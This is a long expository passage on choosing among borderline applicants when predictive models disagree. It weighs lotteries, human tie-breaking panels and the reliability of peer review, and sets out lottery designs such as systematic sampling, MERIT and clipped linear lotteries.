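Broome's principle is about claims that are equal or nearly equal, but the department knows only that its evidence does not show whose claim is stronger. C and D could have identical records even if one will finish the degree easily and the other will drop out. If claims depend on true prospects, their claims are far from equal, and a draw has a 50% chance of choosing the candidate with the much weaker one. Broome did not intend lotteries as a remedy for ignorance. As Piller explains, even an expert who understood everybody's claims would draw lots if the claims were equal.

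A draw is still defensible here, but only with the further premise that selectors should treat people alike if their evidence does not separate them. Boyle (1997) defended this premise before the Royal Statistical Society in *Organizations selecting people*, arguing that a fair process treats as equals all those who are "not measurably different". When the evidence on C and D is the same, choosing C outright has the same 50% chance of favouring the weaker claim as a draw does. The draw therefore adds no risk, and it avoids treating the two differently without a reason.

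One could instead say that an applicant's claim depends on what the applicant has shown, so equally good applications create equal claims whatever happens later. Both approaches assume that the department has made a reasonable effort to find out more about the applicants. It cannot make their claims equal by ignoring grades or refusing to hold an interview that would take little effort.

When the evidence slightly favours C, a draw does increase the risk of choosing the weaker candidate. In the earlier example of an averaged ranking, C led D by 1.5 percentage points and had a 62% chance of being the stronger of the two. Choosing C therefore gives the place to the stronger candidate 62% of the time, compared with 50% for an equal draw and about 53% for a draw weighted 62 to 38. However, an equal draw lowers the average chance of success by only 0.75 percentage points, and someone who accepts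 Broome's theory could reasonably think the added fairness is worth that reduction.

Stone's argument applies without an extra premise when a selector doesn't know which candidate is stronger, because it concerns the reasons the selector actually has. Slight leads are a bigger problem for the argument, since even a 62% chance that C is stronger is a good reason to choose C. Because model scores rarely tie, the argument would seldom allow drawing lots unless the department first decided that leads below a certain size are too unreliable to count.

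### The last place

The table gives the chances of C, D and E, in that order, under each argument. In the middle column, C has a 0.64 chance of finishing, D and E each have a 0.62 chance, and the model counts are four, three and three. In the last column, nothing distinguishes the three candidates.

| Argument | C slightly ahead | No difference in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Broome, if claims are proportional to the chance of finishing | 34%, 33%, 33% | one third each |
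| Jain and colleagues, with weights from the model counts | 40%, 30%, 30% | one third each |
| Stone, if C's lead counts as a good reason | C gets the place | one third each |
| Hooker, if C's lead means a stronger claim | C gets the place | one third each |
| Applicants have no claims, and the department wants the best student | C gets the place | any choice, including a draw |

An equal draw gives each applicant a chance within one percentage point of Broome's 34%, 33% and 33%. If the three claims are that close, the department can hold an equal draw without deciding whether a weighted draw would be fairer. It still has to decide whether C's lead of 0.02 is a good enough reason not to hold a draw.

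## Letting human judges decide the close cases

The department has one place left for C, D and E, and its models put C only 0.02 ahead. It could ask a few lecturers to read the three applications and choose, instead of acting on that lead or drawing lots. Many institutions already rely on people in this way. Lee and colleagues report that Virginia Tech, for example, recently added an AI scoring system to its essay reading but left every final decision to its admissions staff. How well using judges settles close cases depends on whether they have information the model lacks, and on whether other judges would choose the same person.

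### What people can add

Human judges often have better information. Lee and colleagues' models used grades, courses, essays, activities and demographic facts, but not recommendation letters or school counsellors' reports. The officers also had the letters. An eleventh model trained on the department's records would lack most of the same information as the other ten, whereas a letter explaining why D's grades fell in one year might decide the case.

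Such information is useful even if it is imperfect. Suppose the model scores two candidates equally, and a judge's estimate of the difference between them has a correlation of r with the true difference. If both differences follow a normal distribution, the judge picks the better candidate with this probability (with the arcsine in radians):

chance of picking the better candidate = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

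The chance is 56% when r is 0.2 and 67% when r is 0.5. So even a fairly poor judge does better than a draw, which has a 50% chance, as long as r is above zero.

A committee can also weigh different kinds of merit, for example by discussing whether the department needs the mathematician or the violinist more. The value of one applicant may depend on who else gets in. If A and B are both theorists, the committee might prefer E, who has worked in a laboratory, even though E would not be its first choice for a single place. A model that scores each application separately can't make that adjustment.

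Finally, colleagues can ask a judge for reasons, and the judge may change her mind. For *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) filmed panels of experienced reviewers for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American funder of medical research. In one meeting, three reviewers each gave an application a 4 on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. The chair remarked that this was a very good score given the serious concerns they had raised, and all three changed it to a 5.

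### The admissions experiment

Officers who see a score may simply follow it, in which case the model's arbitrary distinctions between candidates carry over into the final decision. Lee and colleagues tested this at the highly selective American university described earlier, during its 2022 admissions cycle. Inventing low scores for some applicants would have been unethical, so they used the disagreement between their two similarly accurate models. Both models scored all 19,545 applications. For each application, officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and did not know which model had produced it.

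For 14,305 applicants (73.2%), the models gave different deciles, and the draw determined whether the officers saw the higher or the lower one.

| Applicants | Number | Admitted if officers saw the lower score | Admitted if officers saw the higher score | Difference in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.20% | 4.48% | 0.29 (0.48) |
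| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 3.71% | 4.27% | 0.56 (0.46) |
| Both groups | 14,305 | about 4.0% | about 4.4% | 0.42 (0.33) |

Showing officers the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. The effect also did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores. Showing Model 1's score when it was three deciles higher lowered the admission rate by 3.7 points, while showing Model 2's score when it was four deciles higher raised it by 3.7 points. If officers had been following the scores, showing the higher one should have raised the rate each time, and by more when the gap was wider. The officers therefore did not pass on accidental differences between the models to any large extent.

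The experiment could have missed a smaller effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The university admitted only 5.44% of all applicants and about 4% of those on whom the models disagreed, so an effect of one point would raise a typical applicant's chance in the second group by a quarter. The choice of score would then have decided roughly 70 of about 1,060 places. If the true effect were half a point, an experiment of this size would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it.

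Most of these applicants were also far from being admitted. The 3,561 whom the models placed differently, and whom at least one model put in the top two deciles, are a better guide to close cases. The university admitted about 9% of them. Lee and colleagues found an average effect of −0.5 points in this group, but the group is so small that the margin of error is about two points either way.

The researchers could not tell why the scores had so little influence. Officers may have ignored them, or used them but treated small differences as meaningless. Admission rates rose with the displayed decile, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that officers used the scores. But the models had learned to predict the university's past decisions from much the same files, so the rates would have risen even if no officer had looked at a score. The university presented the scores as a rough guide to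 where attention was needed, never as a threshold. An employer whose software marks candidates for rejection might get a different result.

The experiment cannot show that the officers' choices were consistent, because no second group of officers decided the same cases. Officers who ignored the scores and tossed a coin for every file would also have produced an effect of zero. Lee and colleagues did not measure how the admitted students later performed, so there is no evidence on whether the officers chose better people than a model or a draw would have.

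### When people override a score

Other public services have more experience of people departing from a model's advice, and Lee and colleagues summarise several studies of it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports about children to investigate. Cheng and colleagues found that the score alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children, and that the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. A smaller gap does not by itself mean that the workers investigated the right families, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found more direct evidence of good judgement at a child-welfare hotline. Workers there were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

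In Kentucky, a bail reform gave judges a recommended default based on a risk score. Albright found that they overrode it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which increased the racial disparity in pretrial detention. In Virginia, judges who received risk scores at sentencing were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. They may have seen youth as a reason for mercy, a consideration that a prediction of reoffending leaves out.

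The hotline workers seem to have corrected the tool's errors, while the Kentucky judges treated people with similar scores differently by race. Having a person in charge guarantees neither result. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people supervising automated recommendations were less likely to step in on the least accurate ones. Ben Green writes that governments have repeatedly used human oversight to justify systems without fixing their faults.

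A department that lets lecturers overrule the model's ranking should therefore record every change and the reason for it, and compare the changes across groups of applicants. Each record has to name both the applicant who gained a place and the one who lost it.

### How often human judges agree

The best evidence on consistency comes from research funding, because several reviewers usually score the same application. Researchers summarise the reviewers' agreement as reliability, the expected correlation between two independent reviewers' scores for the same applications. It is 1 if the scores match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

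Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging several independent reviews improves it, according to a standard formula in which R₁ is the reliability of one review and R_J that of the average of J reviews:

R_J = J × R₁ / (1 + (J − 1) × R₁)

At the Research Council of Norway, a single review had a reliability (R₁) of 0.23. Applications had about 3.5 reviews each, so the average of their scores had a reliability of about 0.5. The council would need eleven reviews per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

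Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, calculated how often selection at a given reliability picks the wrong people. They assume that true quality and reviewers' errors both follow normal distributions, so that the average score has a correlation of √R_J with true quality. The share of wrong selections then depends only on the reliability, R_J, and the selection rate. With a reliability of 0.5 and places for the top 20%, about 43% of those selected are not in the true top 20%. With places for the top 10%, about 53% are not in the true top 10%. These are minimum figures, because reviewers may also agree about qualities that don't matter.

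Reviewers disagree most about strong applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications, but only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones.

In 2018, Pier's research group published a study in which 43 reviewers rated the same 25 NIH applications. It found no agreement about the applications' quality, with an estimated reliability of zero. The reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. Some commentators concluded that peer review is completely arbitrary.

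Statisticians objected that all 25 applications had won funding, either at once or after revision. Correlations shrink when everything under review is good, because the applications differ little in quality. Using 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, they estimated the reliability of a single review at 0.34 and of three reviews at 0.61. When they kept only the best two-thirds of those applications, the estimate for a single review dropped to zero. They also warned that with two or three reviews per application, the usual method can give an estimate of zero when the true reliability is somewhat higher.

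This is a good defence of peer review in general, but it doesn't help human tie-breaking much. Borderline candidates are also a narrow group, so the department should expect agreement on them to be closer to the low figures than to 0.61. The NIH asks reviewers to place each application on a scale that covers every possible application, but they might make finer distinctions if they compared only a few similar ones. The lecturers should therefore read C, D and E side by side and rank them, rather than score each one out of ten.

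*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among the experts who assessed proposals for a large European fellowship and training programme, both before and after they met. An institution can't assume that its judges will be either consistent or inconsistent.

Hesselberg and colleagues found that lasting differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on which reviewer read which application, so a funder could not remove most of the disagreement by adjusting the scores of a few unusually harsh reviewers. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed roughly 15% more than others, perhaps because they noticed more points on which specialists differ. Those with a duty to review in depth disagreed roughly 6% less.

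According to recent research cited in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, low agreement also arises mainly because the judgement has many sides, not because the judges are incompetent. Suppose one lecturer prefers C for her mathematics and another prefers D for his laboratory work. Neither has made a mistake, and a funder or university may want both views represented. But if only one lecturer is free on the day, C's place depends on which one it is. People's ability to weigh different merits is one of the best reasons for using them, but it also produces arbitrary results unless the department first decides what it wants.

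### Why agreement within a panel is not enough

Committees usually discuss candidates before deciding, and members tend to agree by the end. Pier and colleagues tested whether discussion makes the result more dependable. They recruited 42 reviewers, divided them into four panels, and gave the panels applications from a pool of 25. As at the NIH, three reviewers in each panel scored each application before the meeting, and the panel discussed only the better-scoring half.

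They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Within panels, it rose from an average of 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 afterwards. Between panels, it fell from 0.23 to −0.05. Through discussion, each panel had reached a different consensus. The exact figures for agreement between panels are uncertain because they rest on only twelve applications, most of them strong, that at least two panels discussed.

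One application, which the researchers called "Abel", shows how much panels can disagree. The first panel gave it the best score of its meeting, the second gave it a fairly good score, and the third gave it the worst score of any application it discussed. The fourth never discussed it because the application's initial scores were too low.

The conversations suggest why. Reviewers often explained or challenged what a score meant, as the chair did when three reviewers changed their 4 to a 5. This helps a panel apply the scale consistently across its applications, but another panel may settle on a different meaning. Even if judges give reasons and everyone on the first panel is satisfied, a second panel may therefore decide differently.

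### The two-panel test

An institution can test whether its judges are consistent by having two separate panels decide the same borderline cases. Hesselberg and colleagues call this kind of comparison the most direct way to measure a panel's reliability, but say it is usually too expensive. Comparing the panels on only the borderline cases costs less.

In 2014, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that they disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. If they had accepted the same numbers at random, they would have disagreed on about 64. Yet each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. When NeurIPS repeated the exercise in 2021 with 882 papers, the organisers asked which decisions had been close. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More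 Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on only 16.0% if near misses count as agreement, such as a weak acceptance by one committee and a rejection by the other. *Menage a Quoi?* describes how a Canadian health research funder gave 100 fellowship applications to three separate groups of three reviewers.

A university could run the test as follows:

1. Use the set of equally accurate models to list the borderline candidates, before any panel meets.
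2. Form two panels with no members in common, and match them for expertise.
3. Give both panels the same files, the same criteria and the same number of places to fill, but no model scores.
4. Keep the panels apart until each has made its choices.
5. Count how many candidates both panels chose, and compare this with the number expected by chance.

If there are b borderline candidates for q places, two panels choosing at random would share q²/b candidates on average. A useful measure of agreement, with s for the number they actually share, is:

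agreement beyond chance = (s − q²/b) / (q − q²/b)

Agreement beyond chance is 1 if the panels make identical choices and 0 if they agree only as much as chance predicts. Suppose two panels each choose 16 of a faculty's 40 borderline candidates. By chance, they would share 6.4 on average. If they share 12, agreement beyond chance is 0.58. If they share seven, it is only 0.06. Two panels choosing at random would share ten or more about 2% of the time, so sharing ten is fairly good evidence that the panels are responding to something in the files.

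The department is too small to run this test on one year's applicants. Two panels choosing one person from C, D and E would agree a third of the time by chance, so the department needs to pool its borderline candidates over several years or join with other departments.

### Checking the choices against later results

Two panels may agree because they share a prejudice, so the institution should also check whether the people they preferred do better later. But it sees results only for the people it admits, so if it follows the first panel's choices, it will never learn how the candidates that panel rejected would have done. The cleanest solution is to draw lots among the borderline candidates during the test, regardless of the panels' choices. Both favoured and unfavoured candidates will then get places by chance, and the institution can compare their results.

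The comparison would need about 370 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points in completion rates, assuming about 62% of borderline students finish their degrees. Grades give more information per student than completion does, but a single department would still have to wait years to get enough students.

A test of the panel's judgement also needs an outcome worth predicting. According to *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reviewers' scores poorly predicted how productive NIH grants would be. Critics of such research reply that publications and citations are poor measures of novelty and rigour. An institution should settle which outcome measure to use before it sees the results, or supporters of the panel can reject any measure on which the panel does badly.

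| Do the panels agree more than chance? | Do their choices predict later results? | What this recommends |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Let a panel decide the close cases. |
| yes | no | Find out what the panels have in common. Keep them only if it is a criterion the institution would publish. |
| no | yes | Combine the independent rankings of more judges. |
| no | no | Draw lots, or keep the model's order if that does predict results. |

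Panels that often disagree can still be useful judges. Suppose two panels' estimates of the difference between C and D have a correlation of 0.2. The formula for the chance of picking the better candidate also gives the chance that two panels prefer the same person, which here is only 56%. But if the estimates are correlated only because both panels respond to true quality, each estimate has a correlation of √0.2, or 0.45, with the truth. Each panel then picks the better candidate about 65% of the time, and an average of four such panels would do so 75% of the time. An institution that gave up on its judges because they often disagreed would lose that advantage. These accuracy figures are upper limits, however, because some of what panels share will be common prejudice or fashion.

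The faculty can also use the two panels' choices directly. In the example with 40 candidates, it could admit the 12 whom both panels chose and reject the 20 whom neither chose. That would leave four places for the eight candidates whom only one panel chose. The faculty could draw lots among these eight or, if the test has shown that panels predict results, have a third panel decide.

### Inconsistency is a poor substitute for a draw

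Someone could argue that a panel that fails the test can carry on anyway, because its choices are partly random and so already give every borderline candidate a chance. The department would then avoid the embarrassment of a lottery. Jain and colleagues accept part of this argument. Judges disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions in similar cases, so human decisions should vary more across a field than those of a shared model.

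They still reject human inconsistency as a replacement for a deliberate draw. It risks social bias, and nothing ensures that the chances it creates match the strength of people's claims. An institution also cannot set the odds that a lecturer will pick a given candidate, whereas it can design a lottery to suit the number of places and the candidates' scores.

Even a modest bias has a noticeable effect. Suppose C and D are equally good, and a lecturer's errors in judging each of them have a standard deviation of one point. If she also underrates people from D's kind of school by 0.3 points, D's chance of beating C is 42% instead of 50%. Nobody can work out that figure from a single decision, and she may sincerely believe she is being fair. Other applicants from such schools face the same disadvantage in every close case.

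The variation helps protect D from being rejected everywhere. If D competed against equally good rivals for the last place at ten departments, and the lecturers all had this bias but made independent errors, D would lose all ten about 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% under separate fair draws. Biased but independent judges are therefore much closer to a lottery on systemic exclusion than to a shared model, which could reject D every time. They are worse than a lottery for D's group as a whole, which would win 42% of such contests.

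A better defence of human judges is that they read the letters, see what the class lacks and can answer a colleague's question. Their inconsistency is an unwanted by-product. Jain and colleagues' argument doesn't refute this defence, because a draw ignores all such information, and someone who cares about claims should want to know whose claim is stronger. The institution can also reduce bias, for instance by hiding the names of schools, while keeping the judges' knowledge.

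The defence depends on the judges having that knowledge about candidates who are this close. The reviewer studies give reason to doubt that they do, and an institution can settle the question for its own judges with the two-panel test. If the panels agree no more often than they would by chance and their choices predict nothing, the lecturers are spending several hours reading only to give C, D and E unequal chances of unknown size.

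## Designing the draw

Suppose the lecturers are no better than chance at separating the borderline candidates, and the department decides to draw lots. It must settle who gets a place without a draw, who enters the draw, what chance each entrant has, and how to pick the winners so that outsiders can check the result. It should make these decisions before anyone knows which applicants each option would help.

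The examples below use each applicant's chance of finishing the degree, averaged over the department's ten models: 80% for A, 70% for B, 64% for C, 62% for D and E, 58% for F, 40% for G and 35% for H. The top three average 71.3%. A lottery's utility loss is the drop it causes in that average, in percentage points.

### Who gets a place outright

Many research funders draw lots among everyone above a minimum standard. Goldberg and colleagues object that such a draw can pass over a candidate who is clearly better than one of the winners. Under their rule against this, "ex post validity", a candidate may get a place only if everyone the evidence puts clearly above them gets one too. If the department entered A to F in an equal draw for its three places, there would be a 30% chance that F would get a place and A would not. A should therefore have a place before the draw begins.

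B is a harder case, because nine models select B and one does not. The department could accept only candidates whom every model selects, but that rule gets stricter as the department adds models. If 1% of all equally accurate models would leave A out, ten randomly sampled models would all select A about 90% of the time, but a hundred would do so only 37% of the time. Requiring a fixed share of the models avoids this problem. If the department accepts candidates whom at least 90% of the models select and rejects those whom at most 10% select, B gets a place, F is rejected, and C, D and E enter the draw for the last place.

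In a large competition, a 90% threshold can accept more applicants than there are places. With 50 places, as many as 55 applicants could each be selected by 90% of the models. The department would then need to raise the threshold or draw lots among those 55.

### Turning model counts into chances

The department could instead keep B and F in the draw and give all five candidates chances that match their counts. Dividing the counts by ten gives 0.9 for B, 0.4 for C, 0.3 for D, 0.3 for E and 0.1 for F. These add up to two, the number of places left after A, because every model selects exactly three people.

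The simplest way to produce these chances is to draw one of the ten models at random and admit its top three. Nine of the ten models include B in their top three, so B's chance is exactly 90%, and every other candidate's chance is likewise the share of models that include them. However, the draw can produce only ten lists, and every place depends on a single model.

Another obvious method is to put the five names in a hat with tickets in proportion to their weights, draw one name, remove that person's tickets and draw again. This gives different chances:

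| Procedure | A | B | C | D | E | F | Utility loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one model | 100% | 90% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Draw names one at a time | 100% | 75% | 44% | 34% | 34% | 12% | 1.2 |
| Draw two names together, and start again if they match | 100% | 70% | 45% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 1.4 |
| Accept A and B, then draw equally among C, D and E | 100% | 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 0.4 |

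B has 0.9 of a total weight of 2.0, so it wins the first place in 45% of draws. To reach 90% overall, B would also have to win the second place in 45% of draws. But B can win the second place only in the 55% of draws where another candidate took the first, and its share of the remaining tickets then averages about 54%. B therefore wins the second place in only about 30% of all draws, so its overall chance is about 75%, and the other candidates share the 15 percentage points it loses.

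Yu (2010), in *On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement*, proved that drawing names one at a time always makes people's final chances of winning more equal than their weights, and that the effect grows with the number of places. If there are as many places as people, everyone wins whatever their weights. Yu also proved that starting again after a repeated name makes the chances even more equal, as the third row of the table shows.

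The mistake is easy to make because common software draws names one at a time. *Sampling without replacement with unequal probabilities* (freerangestats.info, 2024) explains that the sample() function in R, a programming language for statistics, works this way. The article's author had expected the final chances to match the weights. A department that promised B a 90% chance and then used this function would break its promise without noticing.

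Goldberg and colleagues recommend systematic sampling, a method from the 1940s that gives exact chances and needs only one random number. The department lays the candidates end to end along a line of length two, and each gets a stretch as long as their chance:

| Candidate | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch of the line | 0 to 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1.6 to 1.9 | 1.9 to 2.0 |

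It then draws a number between 0 and 1. The two places go to the people whose stretches contain that number and that number plus one. If the number is 0.47, the winners are B (at 0.47) and D (at 1.47). No stretch is longer than one, so nobody can win twice.

The order of the names determines who can win together, but does not affect anyone's chance of winning. In this order, D and E can never both get a place. Shuffling the names before the draw removes most such patterns.

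The last row of the first table shows what happens if the department applies its 90% and 10% thresholds. B's chance of selection rises from 90% to 100%, F's falls from 10% to zero, and C, D and E each have a one-in-three chance. The utility loss is half that of drawing a model, mainly because B can no longer lose to someone with a lower score.

### What a partial lottery costs

Jain and colleagues describe a partial lottery with two settings, the number of places filled by the draw (k′) and the number of people in it (n′). An institution with k places gives the first k − k′ to the highest scorers and enters the next n′ people in the draw. It then draws names one at a time, and each person's chance in a round is their score divided by the total score of everyone still in the draw. With one place and three people in the draw, the department accepts A and B and gives C, D and E chances of 34%,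 33% and 33%.

If all eight applicants enter for all three places, A has only a 17% chance in the first round, and G has half that. Hooker's objection to letting much weaker claims win therefore applies far more to the full draw than to the partial one.

One study tested several partial lotteries on 2003 Swiss records of 78,294 people who had received no help from unemployment programmes. The task was to give places in such programmes to people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. The study measured utility as the share of selected people who did stay out of work that long. Picking people at random would have given a utility of about 44%.

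One version used eleven models, each trained on a random half of the training data. People whom all eleven put in the top 25% got places outright, and those whom only some put there entered a weighted draw. The comparison was a draw of the same size among the people closest to the cut-off.

| Type of model | Places in the draw | People in the draw | Utility with top scores | Utility with a draw based on disagreement | Utility with a draw near the cut-off |
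|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 6.8% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 15.0% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 39.0% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

With random forests, which average many decision trees, the programme could allocate almost a third of its places by lot and lose only 0.2 percentage points. That is about 1% of the roughly 20 points by which the ranking improved on random selection. The people in the draw must have had nearly the same risk as those they displaced, as a selector would hope of borderline candidates.

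Single decision trees did worse because they disagreed so much. When only the top 10% could get a place, the eleven trees agreed on so few people that 97.4% of the places went into the draw. Utility fell from 69.5% to 64.6%, while a draw of the same size near the cut-off achieved 68.3%. A lottery based on disagreement can therefore reduce utility considerably if the models are unstable, which is another reason to average or improve them first.

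The paper is inconsistent about the weights. Its text sets them by the share of models that select each person, but its pseudocode passes the original scores to the draw. In the department's case, drawing names one at a time with model shares as weights gives B a 75% chance and F 12%, as before. With the scores, B gets 44% and F gets 37%, because 0.58 is not much smaller than 0.70. An institution that copies the method should decide which weights it wants and calculate each candidate's chance of selection before using it.

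The researchers also tried a draw for unusual people, about whom a model has little evidence. They measured how far each person's record was from the training data and put the most unusual 20% in a pool. They then drew lots among the whole pool, with equal chances, for any places the ranking would have given to its members. If G's record is unlike those of past applicants, this might be the only draw G could enter. But with random forests, this draw lowered utility by 0.4 points even though it covered only 1.0% of places, presumably because the pool contained many people with little risk of long unemployment.

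### How much a draw reduces systemic exclusion

Jain and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people applying to several institutions. Each person had a true claim between 0 and 1, and every institution saw that claim with its own small random error. The researchers varied the distribution of claims, the selection rate and the size of the errors. In all the cases they describe, a weighted lottery at each institution substantially reduced the share of people whom every institution rejected.

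A partial lottery reduces systemic exclusion by less but also gives up less utility. When claims were normally distributed and more than two institutions each accepted 25% of people, the best partial lotteries that gave up about 2% of utility cut systemic exclusion by more than 20%.

These simulations make several assumptions that favour lotteries. The institutions all want the same thing and see almost the same scores, so without draws they choose almost the same people. Every candidate applies to every institution, and nobody with a second offer gives it up for someone else. Jain and colleagues claim only that a lottery helps if systemic exclusion is high enough to begin with. Where employers already disagree a good deal, there is less exclusion to remove.

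The size of the draw also limits how far separate lotteries can reduce the share of people rejected everywhere. Suppose several institutions use the same ranking. Each accepts the top 12.5% outright and holds its own draw among the next 25% to select another 12.5%. With three institutions, about 66% of people are rejected everywhere, compared with 75% if none of the institutions draws lots. Adding more institutions can never bring the figure below 62.5%, because the bottom 62.5% never enter a draw.

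### MERIT: a lottery based on ranges

A department may trust its models to rate applicants roughly, but not to the second decimal place. Goldberg and colleagues designed a lottery called MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k) for this situation. It uses a range for each candidate instead of a single score. The range could run from the lowest to the highest reviewer's mark, or cover the scores from several plausible models.

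MERIT works as follows:

1. Compare every pair of candidates. If their ranges overlap, either could be better. If one range is entirely above the other, that candidate is better.
2. Accept anyone who is clearly better than at least n − k others, since such a person must be in the top k. Reject anyone who is clearly worse than at least k others.
3. For everyone else, find the selection probabilities that give the best result under the least favourable ranking that the ranges allow.
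4. If someone has a chance of a place while a clearly better candidate is not certain of one, move chance from the weaker to the stronger until the weaker has none or the stronger is certain.
5. Draw the winners by systematic sampling.

The third step is an optimisation problem. With pᵢ for the selection probability of candidate i, it looks for

the p that maximises: the minimum, over all possible rankings, of Σ pᵢ × [1 if i is in the top k of that ranking, otherwise 0]

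where each pᵢ is between 0 and 1 and they add up to k. In other words, MERIT maximises the number of truly top candidates that the institution can expect to select in the worst case. There can be far too many rankings to check one by one. The program therefore starts with a few, finds those under which its current answer does badly, adds them to the problem and solves it again. It handled more than 11,000 conference papers in under five minutes on a laptop.

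Suppose the department's ten models give these ranges:

| Candidate | Range of scores | Chance under MERIT |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.77–0.83 | 100% |
| B | 0.64–0.76 | 80% |
| C | 0.60–0.68 | 40% |
| D | 0.58–0.66 | 40% |
| E | 0.58–0.66 | 40% |
| F | 0.54–0.62 | 0% |
| G | 0.36–0.44 | 0% |
| H | 0.31–0.39 | 0% |

A is clearly better than everyone else and gets a place. G and H are each clearly worse than six others, so they are out. Two places remain for B to F. B's range is above F's but overlaps those of C, D and E, so the two best of the five could be any pair except one that includes F without B.

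If the department simply took B and C, it would pick neither of the best two if those were really D and E. Under MERIT's chances, it would pick on average 0.8 of the best two if they are D and E or B and F, and 1.2 if they are B and C. No other chances guarantee more than 0.8. To beat 0.8 whichever two of C, D and E were best, the department would have to give those three chances that add up to more than 1.2, which would leave less than 0.8 for B and F.

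F has no chance because of the fourth step. The guarantee would still hold if B and F split the 80%, with at least half going to B, but F could then win a place while B, who is clearly better, lost.

This justification for randomness depends on distrusting the exact scores. Goldberg and colleagues prove that if a selector fully trusts a probability model of candidates' quality, some fixed choice has at least as high an expected quality as any lottery. On the department's averages, that choice is A, B and C, and MERIT's utility loss is 0.9 points. This loss is in exchange for protection if the averages are wrong. In simulations of peer review, MERIT performed about as well on expected quality as the Swiss National Science Foundation's lottery, and better in the worst case, which is what it optimises.

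MERIT treats C and D as equals because their ranges overlap, even if every model ranks C above D. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that MERIT cannot easily use direct comparisons between two proposals, which a funder may have.

Another problem is that adding a place can reduce a candidate's chance of selection. Suppose only two candidates could be the best, so with one place each has a 50% chance. With two places, the first might be certain to get in, while the second competes with two more candidates for the remaining place and has only a one-in-three chance. When the researchers applied the Swiss foundation's selection rule to its 2020 data, some proposals' chances fell from 75% to 52% when the number of awards rose from 89 to 90. They offer a version of MERIT that prevents this, but it may give a weaker worst-case guarantee.

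### Smoothing the edges of the lottery group

A partial lottery is supposed to make tiny differences in scores matter less, but it creates two new cut-offs, one between rejection and the draw and one between the draw and acceptance. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which eight proposals compete for two awards. One proposal wins outright, and two others enter a draw for the second award, each with a 50% chance. One reviewer then raises the mark of a fourth proposal by one point. That proposal joins the draw, so its chance rises from zero to a third, and the chances of the other two fall to a third.

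To see how large such jumps can be on real data, they simulated choosing 10% of the accepted papers for talks at two machine learning conferences, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024. Changing a single review by one point shifted a paper's chance of selection by as much as 31 percentage points at ICLR and 32 at NeurIPS under MERIT, and by as much as 53 and 63 points under the Swiss foundation's method. These are the worst cases among thousands of reviews, so a typical one-point change probably does much less, but an applicant in the worst case would still have good reason to complain.

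Their solution is the Clipped Linear Lottery, in which a candidate's chance rises in a straight line with their score until it reaches 100%. With uᵢ for the score of candidate i:

pᵢ = w × uᵢ + b, with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1

The institution chooses the slope, w. A computer then finds a value of b that makes the chances add up to the number of places. If a range of values works, they all give the same chances.

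The paper gives an example with four candidates for two places, a slope of 2 and a b of −0.6. A candidate with a score of 0.4 gets a chance of 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, and one with a score of 0.7 gets 0.8. The weakest candidate's result is zero or less, so that candidate's chance is 0. The strongest candidate's result is one or more, so that candidate's chance is 1. The four chances add up to two, and systematic sampling can then pick the winners.

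With the department's eight applicants and three places, the slope makes a large difference:

| Slope | A | B | C | D | E | F | G and H | Utility loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 58% | 46% | 42% | 42% | 34% | 0% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 100% | 74% | 44% | 34% | 34% | 14% | 0% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 47% | 27% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0.4 |

A gentle slope puts more people in the draw and makes each person's chances less sensitive to small changes in their score. At a slope of 2, even A might be rejected. A steep slope comes closer to taking the top three.

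This prevents a small change in a score from having a large effect. If one person's score changes by δ, the absolute changes in everyone's chances add up to at most 2wδ, where w is the slope. At a slope of 5, lowering C's score by 0.02 reduces C's chance from 44% to 36% and raises those of B, D, E and F by two percentage points each. These changes add up to 0.16, within the limit of 0.20.

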